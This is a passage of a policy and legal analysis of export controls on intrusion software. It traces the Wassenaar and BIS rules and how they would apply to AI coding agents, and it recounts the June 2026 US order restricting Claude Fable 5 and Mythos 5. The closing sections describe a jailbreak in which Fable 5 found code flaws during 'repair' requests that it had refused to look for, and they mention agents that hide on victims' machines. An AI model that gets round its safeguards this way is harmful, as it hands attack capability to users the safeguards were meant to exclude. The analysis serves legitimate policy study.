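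Bratus and colleagues proposed a different definition, based on "exfiltration", the removal of data. It would cover software designed to transmit data that it did not create, unless the data's creator or the system's user or administrator had given informed permission. The definition would directly cover FinSpy but not sandboxes or exploit generators. It would miss a program that takes over a machine without sending anything out. Its advantage is that it depends on the victim's lack of consent, which is what makes spyware objectionable, rather than on the technique. The Wassenaar members did not adopt it.

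### Reporting a flaw to a foreign company

Researchers also feared that they would need a licence to tell a foreign company about a vulnerability in its product. BIS officials told Privacy International that researchers would not need one, and BIS repeated this in its FAQ. It would not control information about how to find a vulnerability, what causes it or how to test for it. A researcher could send the company a proof of concept without a licence, and anything the researcher published would fall outside the rules.

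However, BIS would control the information needed to build an exploit that reliably defeats protective countermeasures, and information on how to prepare an exploit for delivery. EFF could not see how a researcher could submit a working proof of concept without disclosing some of the information on preparing an exploit for delivery.

Suppose the volunteer who maintains the picture program lives in Japan and an American researcher finds the memory error. Under the FAQ, the researcher could send the crashing file and an account of the cause without a licence. An explanation of how to reliably get around the randomised memory layout would need a licence unless it was public. Bratus argues that companies need this explanation most, because they give low priority to flaws that existing defences already block. Publishing it first would remove the need for a licence but expose everyone who uses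 the program to attack. EFF adds that many reports to companies are never made public, or only in part.

The objection therefore holds, but for a smaller class of cases than many commenters thought. Routine reports were safe under the FAQ, which was guidance and not part of the rule, but detailed reports on the most serious flaws were not. The question appears again in the FAQ that BIS (2022) published on the American rule now in force.

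### Colleagues and students from abroad

Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as a "deemed export" to the foreigner's home country, even when both people are in the United States. An American laboratory could therefore break the rule without sending anything abroad. Bratus, who teaches at Dartmouth College, supervised foreign graduate students on research into electricity-grid devices. The devices' makers gave his group access only under non-disclosure agreements, so the exemption for published work did not cover this research. He also pointed to the private training courses that speakers sell at security conferences, whose materials usually stay unpublished.

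BIS did not really dispute this. It said in the FAQ that research alone would not require a licence unless it involved a transfer or a deemed export of controlled technology. A team of mixed nationalities working on unpublished exploits would routinely make such transfers. The favourable review for subsidiaries and business partners would have made approval likely, but the companies would still have had to apply.

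The proposed licensing rules would have burdened small firms more than large ones. According to Roll Call's *Proposed Tech-Export Rules Bashed by Companies, Researchers*, an exporter could get a licence valid for four years by specifying the countries, technologies and intended uses. Large companies have lawyers to handle such applications, but Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware told Roll Call that many researchers work in firms of one or two people, who would stop sharing what they found.

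Even large companies could struggle with the rules. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of Pwn2Own, a contest in Japan where hackers demonstrate new flaws in widely used products. It had already spent more than $1 million on legal fees trying to comply with Japan's version of the Wassenaar rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. This is the best-documented harm from the dispute, and it arose under Japanese rules, which did not include the American additions.

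### Waiting for a licence

Defenders often have to work quickly, and licensing could delay them without slowing attackers, who don't apply for licences. In *Pardon the “intrusion”* (2016), Microsoft asked what would happen if an engineer fixing a flaw or analysing a break-in had to stop for several weeks during a licence review. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American delegation at Wassenaar, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that paperwork could have caused days or weeks of delay in responding to WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in May 2017.

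The logic is sound, but both cases are hypothetical. By Moussouris's own account, every member except the United States had put the controls into national law before 2017. WannaCry was therefore a partial test of the controls, and she does not describe any defender in those countries who had to wait for a licence. Perhaps officials there read the entry narrowly, or defenders ignored it. Either would explain why the delays didn't happen, but would do little to justify the text.

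### The British reading

Privacy International supported controls on spyware but agreed that the American draft needed work. It blamed BIS's drafting more than the agreed entry. According to its correspondence with the British licensing department, Britain had applied the entry since the start of 2015 without restricting vulnerability research, reports of flaws, zero-day exploits as such, tools for unlocking iPhones, or fuzzers, which feed a program random or damaged input to see whether it breaks. BIS told the group that it intended something similar and that the draft did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits.

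This was only partly reassuring, because an official's letter protects researchers less than the text itself does, and officials can change their minds. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Bromley and Maletta (2025) see signs that some governments do use the entry to control certain advanced penetration-testing tools and exploits, citing a British government note from August 2015. In *Now Can We Please Just Stop Trying to Ban Software?*, EFF argued that the 2013 definitions were too vague for any country to apply without discouraging research.

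Officials in Britain and the United States, two close allies, started from the same wording. The British concluded that zero-day exploits needed no licence, while the Americans drafted a presumption against licensing anything that supported them.

### The encryption precedent

Many people in the dispute had been through a similar one over encryption. During the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The FBI investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, from 1993 to 1996 for exporting munitions without a licence. The Wassenaar members added strong encryption to their own list in 1998. According to Ruohonen and Kimppa, the European Union abolished the encryption controls for trade between its members in 2000, and the Clinton administration then relaxed the American rules for exports to the EU and several other countries.

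Bratus and colleagues cited this history as a warning. They compared the new entry to a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing, and argued that the old controls had held back practical encryption for everyone, including government agents. Privacy International mentioned its own campaign against the encryption controls while defending controls on spyware. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that this split was new, since human rights groups had almost all opposed the encryption rules, whereas several had pushed for the spyware entry.

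American courts had also considered whether such rules restrict speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rules were valid, and said that judges should also weigh what the code can do.

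Critics could cite these rulings, which had not settled the law. EFF thought restrictions on sharing vulnerability research would raise First Amendment problems. It left the detailed argument out of its comments because it expected BIS to leave such questions to the courts. BIS dropped the draft before any court could consider it.

Encryption and spyware also differ in how much their users depend on the supplier. Anyone with a copy of PGP could use it without help from Zimmermann. Anderson points out that government spyware depends on its supplier for installation, support and constant updates, so the supplier can see where its product ends up and officials can hold the supplier to the terms of a licence. A remotely accessed coding agent is like spyware, since the provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas an open-weight model is like PGP because anyone with a copy can run it without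 the developer's help.

### Withdrawal and the 2017 amendments

A senior Commerce official told Congress in January 2016 that BIS had received more than 260 comments, virtually all of them negative. Over a hundred members of Congress had also signed a letter asking the national security adviser to step in (Hall, 2016, *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*). In July 2015, BIS said it would drop the draft and write another. On 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States had asked the other Wassenaar members to remove the control on technology for developing intrusion software altogether.

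The Americans needed consensus to remove the control, but in December 2016 the other members refused and agreed only to minor changes. One of these probably mattered more than "minor" suggests. The control had covered software specially designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the new wording covered software for "command and control" of it. A sandbox communicates with malware but doesn't command it, so the change met Bratus's objection about sandboxes. Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018) dates the rewording to 2017, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017), the official list for that year, doesn't include it.

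In December 2017 the members agreed to the exemptions researchers had wanted most. The control on technology no longer applies to vulnerability disclosure or to cyber incident response, which means sharing information about an attack to deal with it. Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017) describes another change, which removes controls on software that only delivers updates authorised by the owner or administrator of the receiving system, as long as the updated program is not itself intrusion software or a tool for producing or controlling it. The members also added a note that the exemptions do not reduce national authorities' right to check that exporters are complying.

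Moussouris called the result a victory "not of perfection, but of progress". The researcher in the earlier example could now send the maintainer in Japan the whole explanation, including how to get around the memory defences. Deemed exports also became less of a problem for disclosure and incident response, though a private training course would not obviously count as either.

The exemptions cover technology but not tools. Bromley and Maletta observe that the 2017 notes did not expressly exclude penetration-testing tools or exploits. A company that sells a private product for generating exploits is in much the same position as before.

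The amendments also require officials to find out why information was shared. Under the 2013 text, they had to determine what a product or a piece of information could do, which an engineer could establish by examining it. Under the exemptions, the same explanation of an exploit is exempt if the sender is reporting a flaw but needs a licence if the sender is advising a spyware company. This distinction is sensible and works when the sender knows the reason for the message, but a provider that receives only a request to analyse some code would find it much harder to apply.

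### Did the control reduce spyware sales?

The evidence on the controls' effects is poor, and most of it comes from people who had already taken a position. Eva Galperin of EFF told Roll Call that Italy's adoption of the rules "never slowed down" Hacking Team, a Milan company whose customers included repressive governments. She relied on internal company documents leaked in July 2015, about six months after the EU rules took effect, so they show little about the rules' later effects. Privacy International reported that Hacking Team said it was complying and that German authorities had received applications to export spyware, so companies were at least asking for permission.

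EU states usually approved applications to export cyber-surveillance technology. A group of journalists counted at least 317 approvals and 14 refusals over three years, according to The Correspondent's *How European spy technology falls into the wrong hands*. Only 17% of the permits were for countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as free. The count covers every kind of surveillance technology, so it doesn't show how many permits fell under the spyware entry. It also leaves out companies that never applied because they expected a refusal. Governments reached different decisions under the same rules. Denmark and Britain allowed exports of surveillance technology to the United Arab Emirates, while the Netherlands refused on human rights grounds.

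The SIPRI researchers Bromley and Maletta are more positive. They credit the combination of export controls and sanctions with "significant results", including better records of who sells what to whom and a legal basis for prosecuting companies that evade licensing. They do not count sales before and after 2013, which would be hard to do. Of the states that control these exports, they name only Britain and Switzerland as publishing licence data detailed enough to identify spyware.

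Their survey does make it less likely that sales continued because the makers were out of reach. It found 43 companies that make spyware, in 18 states. Only the two in China are based outside the states that the survey lists as applying the Wassenaar controls, though it had less information on China and Russia than on Europe and North America. Israel, which has the most companies with 11, is not a member but applies the controls anyway. If about 100 countries have bought commercial intrusion capabilities, as British intelligence estimates, then many of those sales probably came from companies that needed a licence and either got one or ignored the rule.

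## Does a coding agent fall under today's export list?

The second American attempt at a rule on intrusion software took effect in January 2022. A general-purpose coding agent almost certainly needs no licence as a hacking tool under this rule, but an attack product built around the same model may need one. This is mainly because the rule applies only to products "specially designed" or modified for intrusion, and covers the tools that launch exploits but not the exploits themselves.

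### The list entries

The Commerce Control List sets out the dual-use items that can need an American export licence. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) added three entries on intrusion. Entry 4A005 covers systems and equipment specially designed or modified to generate, deliver or control intrusion software, 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified for the same purposes, and 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software. The rule also widened an older paragraph, 4E001.a, to cover technology for making or using the products in 4A005 and 4D004. BIS (2022) made the rule final that May.

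Intrusion software itself stays off the list, as in the 2013 agreement. BIS classifies it as EAR99, which means that American export rules apply to it but no list entry describes it. An EAR99 item usually needs no licence unless the country, the customer or the intended use raises a problem.

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation lists the same products under the same numbers as the US list, because both follow the Wassenaar text. German and American makers of spyware consoles therefore face the same wording, but Kolja Brockmann reports in a SIPRI backgrounder that some states interpret "specially designed or modified" more strictly than others.

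### Who can receive listed tools without a licence

Taken alone, the entries would require a licence for almost every destination. License Exception ACE, short for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, removes that requirement for most recipients. It depends on BIS's country groups. Groups E:1 and E:2 hold the countries under the strictest embargoes. Group D has five parts, of which D:1 holds countries that raise national security concerns and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. China is in both. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the current text, gives these results for intrusion products:

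| Recipient | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an E:1 or E:2 country | No |
| A government body of any group D country | No, apart from narrow exceptions for a few partners such as Israel and Taiwan |
| A bank, insurer, civilian medical institution or American subsidiary in a D:1 or D:5 country | Yes |
| Any other private recipient in a D:1 or D:5 country | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
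| A government body or private recipient elsewhere | Yes |

"Government" here includes anyone acting on a government's behalf, and any telecoms company or other utility in which a government holds at least 25% of the votes. The exception also covers most deemed exports, so an American laboratory can usually share controlled technology with a foreign colleague. Researchers had feared that the 2015 draft would prevent this.

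Whoever the recipient is, an exporter can't use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against an information system without the system owner's authorisation. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and infers it when an exporter consciously disregards facts or avoids learning them. Bratus and colleagues proposed a similar consent test in 2014, but as the definition of what the list covers rather than as a condition on an exception.

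BIS expected the rule to affect few shipments. In 2020, the older entries that the rule amended covered 980 shipments worth $39 million. Of these, 120 shipments, worth under $2 million in total, went to D:1 or D:5 countries and would have needed an application. BIS had no trade data for the new entries.

### The "specially designed" test

BIS's current definitions give exporters two steps for deciding whether an item is "specially designed." In the first, an item counts if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the functions in a list entry. BIS gives the example of an entry for equipment that sets off explosives electrically. A bomber could use a garage door opener for this, because it sends a coded signal that makes another device act. But the opener doesn't count as specially designed, because it has a short range and simpler coding than detonating equipment usually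 requires. A transmitter with a longer range and signals specific to blasting caps would count under the first step, since those properties are central to the controlled function.

The second step releases some of the software, parts and accessories caught in the first, but no complete machines. An agent's developer might claim the release for general-purpose products, which covers software developed without knowledge that it was for use with a particular product or type of product, or the release for software meant for use with both listed and unlisted items. Either claim needs documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts.

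### Published software and open weights

The export regulations do not cover published software. eCFR's *Published* defines this as software or technology made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on an open website. An open-weight model will normally qualify. Even if a developer trained a model only to break into computers, the list would not apply once the weights were online. The most debatable cases are models whose licences limit who can redistribute them.

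BIS has made exceptions to this exclusion. Published encryption software stays under the rules unless it meets certain conditions, and so do online files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use to make a firearm. BIS could write a similar exception for published attack tools or model weights, although it would not bind a foreign developer who publishes from abroad.

### The general agent

Suppose an American company ships a closed coding agent, including the harness and the weights, to a business in Japan. This is clearly an export. (The June 2026 order raised the separate question of whether remote use is one.) The company first has to decide what kind of item it is sending. The regulations define software as a collection of programs, which describes the harness well. The weights are numbers that a program uses, and Brockmann thinks a trained model could count as either software or technology.

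If the agent is software, the relevant entry is 4D004, and the dispute is over whether the agent is specially designed to generate intrusion software. Its skill at exploits comes mostly from general coding ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill after Moonshot removed hacking material from its training, which suggests that properties specific to attack account for only a small part of that skill.

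The garage door opener example gives the company only limited help, because BIS excuses the opener partly for performing worse than real detonating equipment, and the newest agents perform at least as well as specialised exploit tools. A BIS lawyer could add that a developer who deliberately trains a model on exploitation tasks has given it the relevant properties "as a result of development". The company would then need a release. The release for general-purpose software fits the agent in spirit, but its examples are aircraft and machine tools, and a program that writes other programs is not obviously "for use in or with" anything.

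The exclusion for software developed solely for use with EAR99 items shows that the wording fits badly. BIS classes intrusion software as EAR99, so someone reading the exclusion literally could argue that it applies even to a spyware console. BIS evidently rejects that reading because it would leave the entry covering nothing, and its guidance treats some exploit-launching tools as listed.

The words "or modified" in 4D004 are a greater risk for the company. If a developer loosens a general model's refusals, as OpenAI did for vetted defenders, and the model will then write exploits, one could argue that the developer has modified it to generate intrusion software. The releases are part of the definition of "specially designed", and it is unclear whether they also protect modified software. The company could reasonably answer that it removed a restriction and added no new function, but a cautious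 exporter would ask BIS for a ruling before shipping such a version abroad.

If the weights are technology, the case for control is weaker under 4E001.a, which covers only "required" technology. BIS explains this term with the example of a product controlled at speeds of 400 MHz or more. If three production methods together reach 399 MHz and two more are needed to reach 400, only those two are required. General training in code resembles the first three methods, since people use it for much else. Unlike 4E001.a, 4E001.c doesn't refer to the note that contains this limit, so a lawyer could argue for a wider reading there. But technology still has to be information necessary for developing intrusion software, and weights trained for every kind of task don't fit that description well.

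Brockmann reaches a similar view on policy grounds, arguing that controls can't include every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. The better reading is that no intrusion entry applies to an ordinary coding agent.

### The same model sold for penetration testing

Suppose a company builds an automated penetration tester around the same model. The product scans a client's network, chooses a flaw, writes an exploit that bypasses memory defences, launches it and controls the compromised machine. Its design documents and advertisements describe those functions, so it cannot qualify for the general-purpose release.

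The answer again depends on entry 4D004. Under BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), a penetration-testing tool is listed if its maker designed or adapted it specifically to launch intrusion software. Port scanners, which look for open connections on a network, and vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them are not listed. If the company sold a version that only reported flaws, that version would not be listed unless the company added the exploit stage, even if the model were identical.

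The FAQ also excludes testing tools that were not designed to avoid detection by monitoring software. The regulation's definition is wider, because a program can also meet it by defeating protective countermeasures. A testing tool that defeats address randomisation without being designed to avoid detection therefore seems to be listed under the regulation but not under the FAQ. An exporter who relied on the FAQ would have a good excuse, but it might not hold up as a legal defence.

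The list may also miss agents that operate from inside the target. BIS says that a program that is itself intrusion software, and is also designed to deliver or control other intrusion software, counts only as intrusion software. An agent that copied itself onto a victim's machine, hid there and attacked others might therefore be unlisted (EAR99), while the console a human tester used to direct it would be listed. Offensive military tools may instead fall under the State Department's arms export rules, which take precedence.

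Most commercial testing products also encrypt their traffic or crack passwords, which puts them under the encryption entry, 5D002, instead of 4D004. Their exporters use a different exception, called ENC. BIS added a restriction to ENC in 2022 that depends on what the exporter knows or has reason to know, according to Global Compliance News' *BIS updates License Exceptions related to cybersecurity items* (2022). In practice, the two exceptions often have the same result. BIS gives the example of a defence or intelligence agency in a D:1 to D:5 country, which can't receive the product without a licence under either exception.

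The company could avoid the list by publishing its harness as open-source software, as Rapid7 does with Metasploit. It could also sell the harness alone and let customers connect a model of their choice. The harness would then be listed, but the model would still count as general-purpose, even though it supplies most of the skill.

### The crashing test and the patch

The maintainer's oversized picture file only crashes a program, so it is not intrusion software, and the list would not cover it even if it were. BIS says it does not control exploits that meet the definition, published or not, and would not ask a company to hand over the details of a zero-day exploit to get a licence. The patch is an ordinary repair, and once the maintainer publishes both files, they are outside the regulations.

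Information about finding a flaw is not controlled, but unpublished information about developing intrusion software falls under 4E001.c. If the agent turned the crash into a reliable attack and wrote up the method, the write-up could be controlled even though the attack code is not.

The 2017 exemption for vulnerability disclosure, in Note 1 to entry 4E001, would usually cover the maintainer. It applies to communicating or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, in order to fix it. Someone with no part in maintaining the program would not qualify, even with the same write-up from the same agent.

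The exemption is also broader for information than for tools. An American researcher could explain a flaw to the government of a group D country without a licence if that government was responsible for fixing it, but would normally need a licence to send the same officials a listed tool to demonstrate the flaw.

### Written advice on building an attack system

The fourth case involves a private manual rather than a program. A consultant in Virginia writes it for a foreign customer, explaining how to build a server that installs hidden software on phones and then controls it. One chapter explains how to defeat memory protections. 4E001.a covers the part on the server because it is technology for developing a 4D004 product, and 4E001.c covers the chapter on memory protections.

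How much of the manual is listed depends on the details. BIS says that describing attackers' tactics or naming vulnerable products is not controlled. A course that anyone can take from a public catalogue is exempt, even if it teaches penetration testing, and so is much private training whose purpose is to fix flaws. Training a foreign organization to exploit a particular flaw, in order to help it attack, is not exempt. To be listed under 4E001.a, the manual also has to contain information peculiar to attack systems, so advice on keeping a server running would not count, however useful it was to the customer.

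BIS says the regulations do not control services, but do apply where a service involves an export of controlled technical data. Providing a written manual plainly involves such an export, even if the consultant describes the work as advice. If the customer is a private company in Japan and the consultant has no reason to expect an unlawful attack, ACE would allow the export without a licence. ACE would not allow it if the customer is a ministry in a group D country.

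### Are a model's answers controlled technology?

A coding agent could write much the same manual. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the export rules already apply to such answers, because they define technology by its content and not by who or what produced it. On this theory, the provider of a closed model is the exporter because it decides who gets access and which requests to filter, and the user abroad is only the recipient. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a provider could be liable even if the user obtained the answer through a jailbreak.

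The article supports the theory with tests by the Law Reform Institute. Working with a specialist in the State Department's arms rules, the institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check the information's accuracy, and the tests covered weapons data, not intrusion technology. But given what agents can now do on exploitation tasks, they can probably produce material covered by 4E001.c.

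The provider's best defence is that the answer is published information, which works when the model repeats a public article. Just Security objects that models also combine scattered public facts into something no source contains, and that an answer to one user is not publication to everyone. The provider could reply that the regulation treats information as published if any individual can obtain it by subscription, and that anyone can subscribe to a chatbot. But that provision assumes the information already exists and is available to all subscribers, so it is a poor fit for an answer written for one person and kept in a private account.

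The theory is a strong reading of the text, but it would be hard to apply to intrusion technology in particular. A provider following the list strictly could let the agent give a foreign user a finished exploit, which is EAR99, but might have to withhold an explanation of how to develop it. A safety team would choose nearly the opposite, since a novice can use the finished exploit at once.

The provider would also have to know where the user is, whether they work for a government and whether they are responsible for fixing the flaw. Users can lie about all of these. Just Security notes that experts may need hours to classify a single piece of information, and that automated filters can't yet do this reliably. Blocking everything that might be controlled would make the models much less useful, but doing nothing leaves the provider at legal risk.

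ACE reduces the problem for the intrusion entries more than this account suggests. If an answer to a private user in Japan or Brazil contains 4E001.c technology, the provider can normally rely on the exception. The main remaining risk comes from foreign governments in group D, most private users in D:1 and D:5 countries, anyone in an embargoed country, and users whose requests give the provider reason to expect an unauthorised break-in. These are roughly the people the rule was written to restrict. ACE also covers most deemed exports of cyber items within the provider's own offices, where foreign employees may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, but it does not cover deemed exports of the weapons data that the institute tested.

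### The model-weights entry, 2025 to 2026

American officials have tried only once to list general AI models directly. Earlier controls on AI software were limited to niche products (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. The rule also added an entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The entry exempted published weights, so it never applied to open-weight models.

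The threshold did not take hacking ability into account. The entry would have covered the weights behind the largest closed coding agents, and therefore all the other uses of those models, but not a small model trained only to write exploits. It controlled transfers of the weights, so a provider that kept its weights on American servers and sold access to the model would not have exported them.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but left it in the regulations. In August 2026, two months after the order against Anthropic, BIS's definitions still referred to 4E091, the rule's entry for model weights. BIS made the formal deletion on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it covers most of the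 rule, including 4E091.

The November rule's title can mislead, because the rule controls remote access to computing power. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data centre selling large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The limit is 12 million units of BIS's measure of total processing performance, counted across linked sites. A data centre owner who starts such sales later also needs a licence.

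The rule does not treat a foreign customer's use of a coding agent as an export, but it affects agents indirectly. Some of the Chinese developers behind the leading open-weight models rent chips abroad. If they lose that supply, their models could fall further behind the closed ones, and a restriction on an American provider would stay effective for longer. It is too early to know whether this will happen.

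### Catch-all controls

An unlisted item can still need a licence because of how it will be used. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, described these "catch-all" controls in an analysis written during the Biden administration. Exporters need a licence to send any American item abroad if they know that the recipient will use it in nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes. Separate rules forbid Americans from supporting such programmes, even with foreign or published software, because these rules apply to the person's activity rather than the item.

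Knowledge has the same broad meaning here as in ACE. BIS can also tell a company that a particular transaction might involve a prohibited use, and the company then needs a licence even if it knew nothing before. An American provider that learned a customer was using its coding agent to design a missile guidance system would therefore already have a legal problem, however the agent is classified.

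Breaking into computers is not one of these weapons uses. ACE's condition on unauthorised access does not change this, because it only removes an exception to a licence requirement, and an EAR99 agent has no such requirement. If a provider shipped a copy of its agent to a private criminal gang in a country under no embargo, knowing that the gang would rob banks with it, the provider would not need a licence under the catch-all controls that CSET describes, and the obvious remedy would be criminal law.

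Other controls narrow the gap where foreign states are involved. BIS requires licences for exports to organisations on a list it keeps. American law already restricted support for foreign military intelligence, and in December 2022 Congress authorised BIS to control Americans' support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service". That could include helping a state hacking unit with an unlisted agent. When CSET wrote, the administration had not announced how it would use this power.

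The EU has a more relevant catch-all in Article 5 of its 2021 regulation, which can require a licence for unlisted cyber-surveillance products when the exporter knows, or the authorities warn, that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. But the regulation defines these as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people, so a general coding agent would raise the same dispute over design as it does under 4D004.

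### What would bring a general agent onto the list

The smallest change would be to drop "specially designed" and list any software capable of generating intrusion software. This would cover coding agents, including old ones that pose little risk, and private tools for automatic exploit generation that companies use on their own products. It would revive the 2015 argument with far more users affected. Published software would remain outside the controls, and ACE would still let most private customers receive the listed products, unless BIS also changed those provisions.

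BIS could instead return to a threshold based on training computation. This would be easy to check from a developer's records, but it would again restrict models for translation, chemistry and office work along with coding agents, and it would not cover a small model specialised for attacks.

A threshold based on measured ability would fit the concern better. BIS already lists chips by performance, and it could list any model that completes a set share of exploitation tasks under agreed test conditions. But the measure would soon be out of date. ExploitBench is already too easy for the strongest models, so their scores on it could not be used to distinguish them from their successors. Companies that write exploits to decide which bugs to fix would also lose access abroad, or have to apply for it, because a model's score is the same whether they or an attacker use it.

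Any of these entries would control the transfer of weights and programs. To cover customers who use an agent over the internet, BIS would also have to treat that use as an export, but it says in the FAQ that running penetration-testing software from an American server is not an export.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials to consider, before listing an emerging technology, whether foreign countries are developing it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, which she says is why agencies have imposed so few. The latest AISI tests support her conclusion for models at the level of Claude Mythos 5, which open-weight developers have caught up with, but support it less for models at the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, which they have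 not.

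## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a single evening. It did not change the control list, which would have required BIS to publish a rule. Instead, it sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The order lasted eighteen days. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market.

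### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. The safeguards were therefore nearly the only difference between the public product and the restricted one.

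Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon reported a way around those safeguards. When asked to repair code, Fable 5 identified flaws that it had declined to look for. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the model or when it first told Anthropic. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. A day of tense calls followed. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, drawing on Politico's reporting, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the participants.

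Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", as quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

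In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to identify these users. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that people can open an account with little more than an email address and without stating their nationality, and can get around country blocks with a cheap service that disguises their location. Knowing every user's location would not have been enough either, because the order also covered foreign persons inside the United States, such as a French engineer in San Francisco.

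That night Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, lost access too. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein warned that these might include some of the researchers best able to fix the fault.

### How Commerce lifted the order

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked who had tested the model, whether other models had the same ability, and what would have to happen before Commerce lifted the requirement.

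On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the order. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could name and approve its users.

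A letter of 30 June ended the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a tightened filter.

Anthropic promised that when a new model materially advances abilities that matter to national security, it will give selected agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, and lend them staff for testing. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and provide computing power for joint research. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Some of this only extends testing arrangements that were nearly two years old. Anthropic could in principle withdraw from all of it, because Commerce no longer has a licence to attach conditions to.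 Apart from its own policy, Anthropic's main reason to keep these promises is that Commerce could send another letter.

### How serious was the bypass?

The administration's case reached the public mainly through David Sacks, its former AI adviser, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks said officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, that Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted by Rozenshtein, and accused the company of putting a consumer product above safety. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

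Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it revealed minor. After reviewing Amazon's evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks, it reported that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

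If Haiku could write the demonstration, Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. But they do not show what the technique could have done on harder targets, because weak and strong models will both succeed on an easy flaw. The administration's worry makes most sense for those harder targets, since a bypass that worked generally would give hundreds of millions of people something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic answers that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which its filters block as a precaution. It adds that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not published any test results that contradict this.

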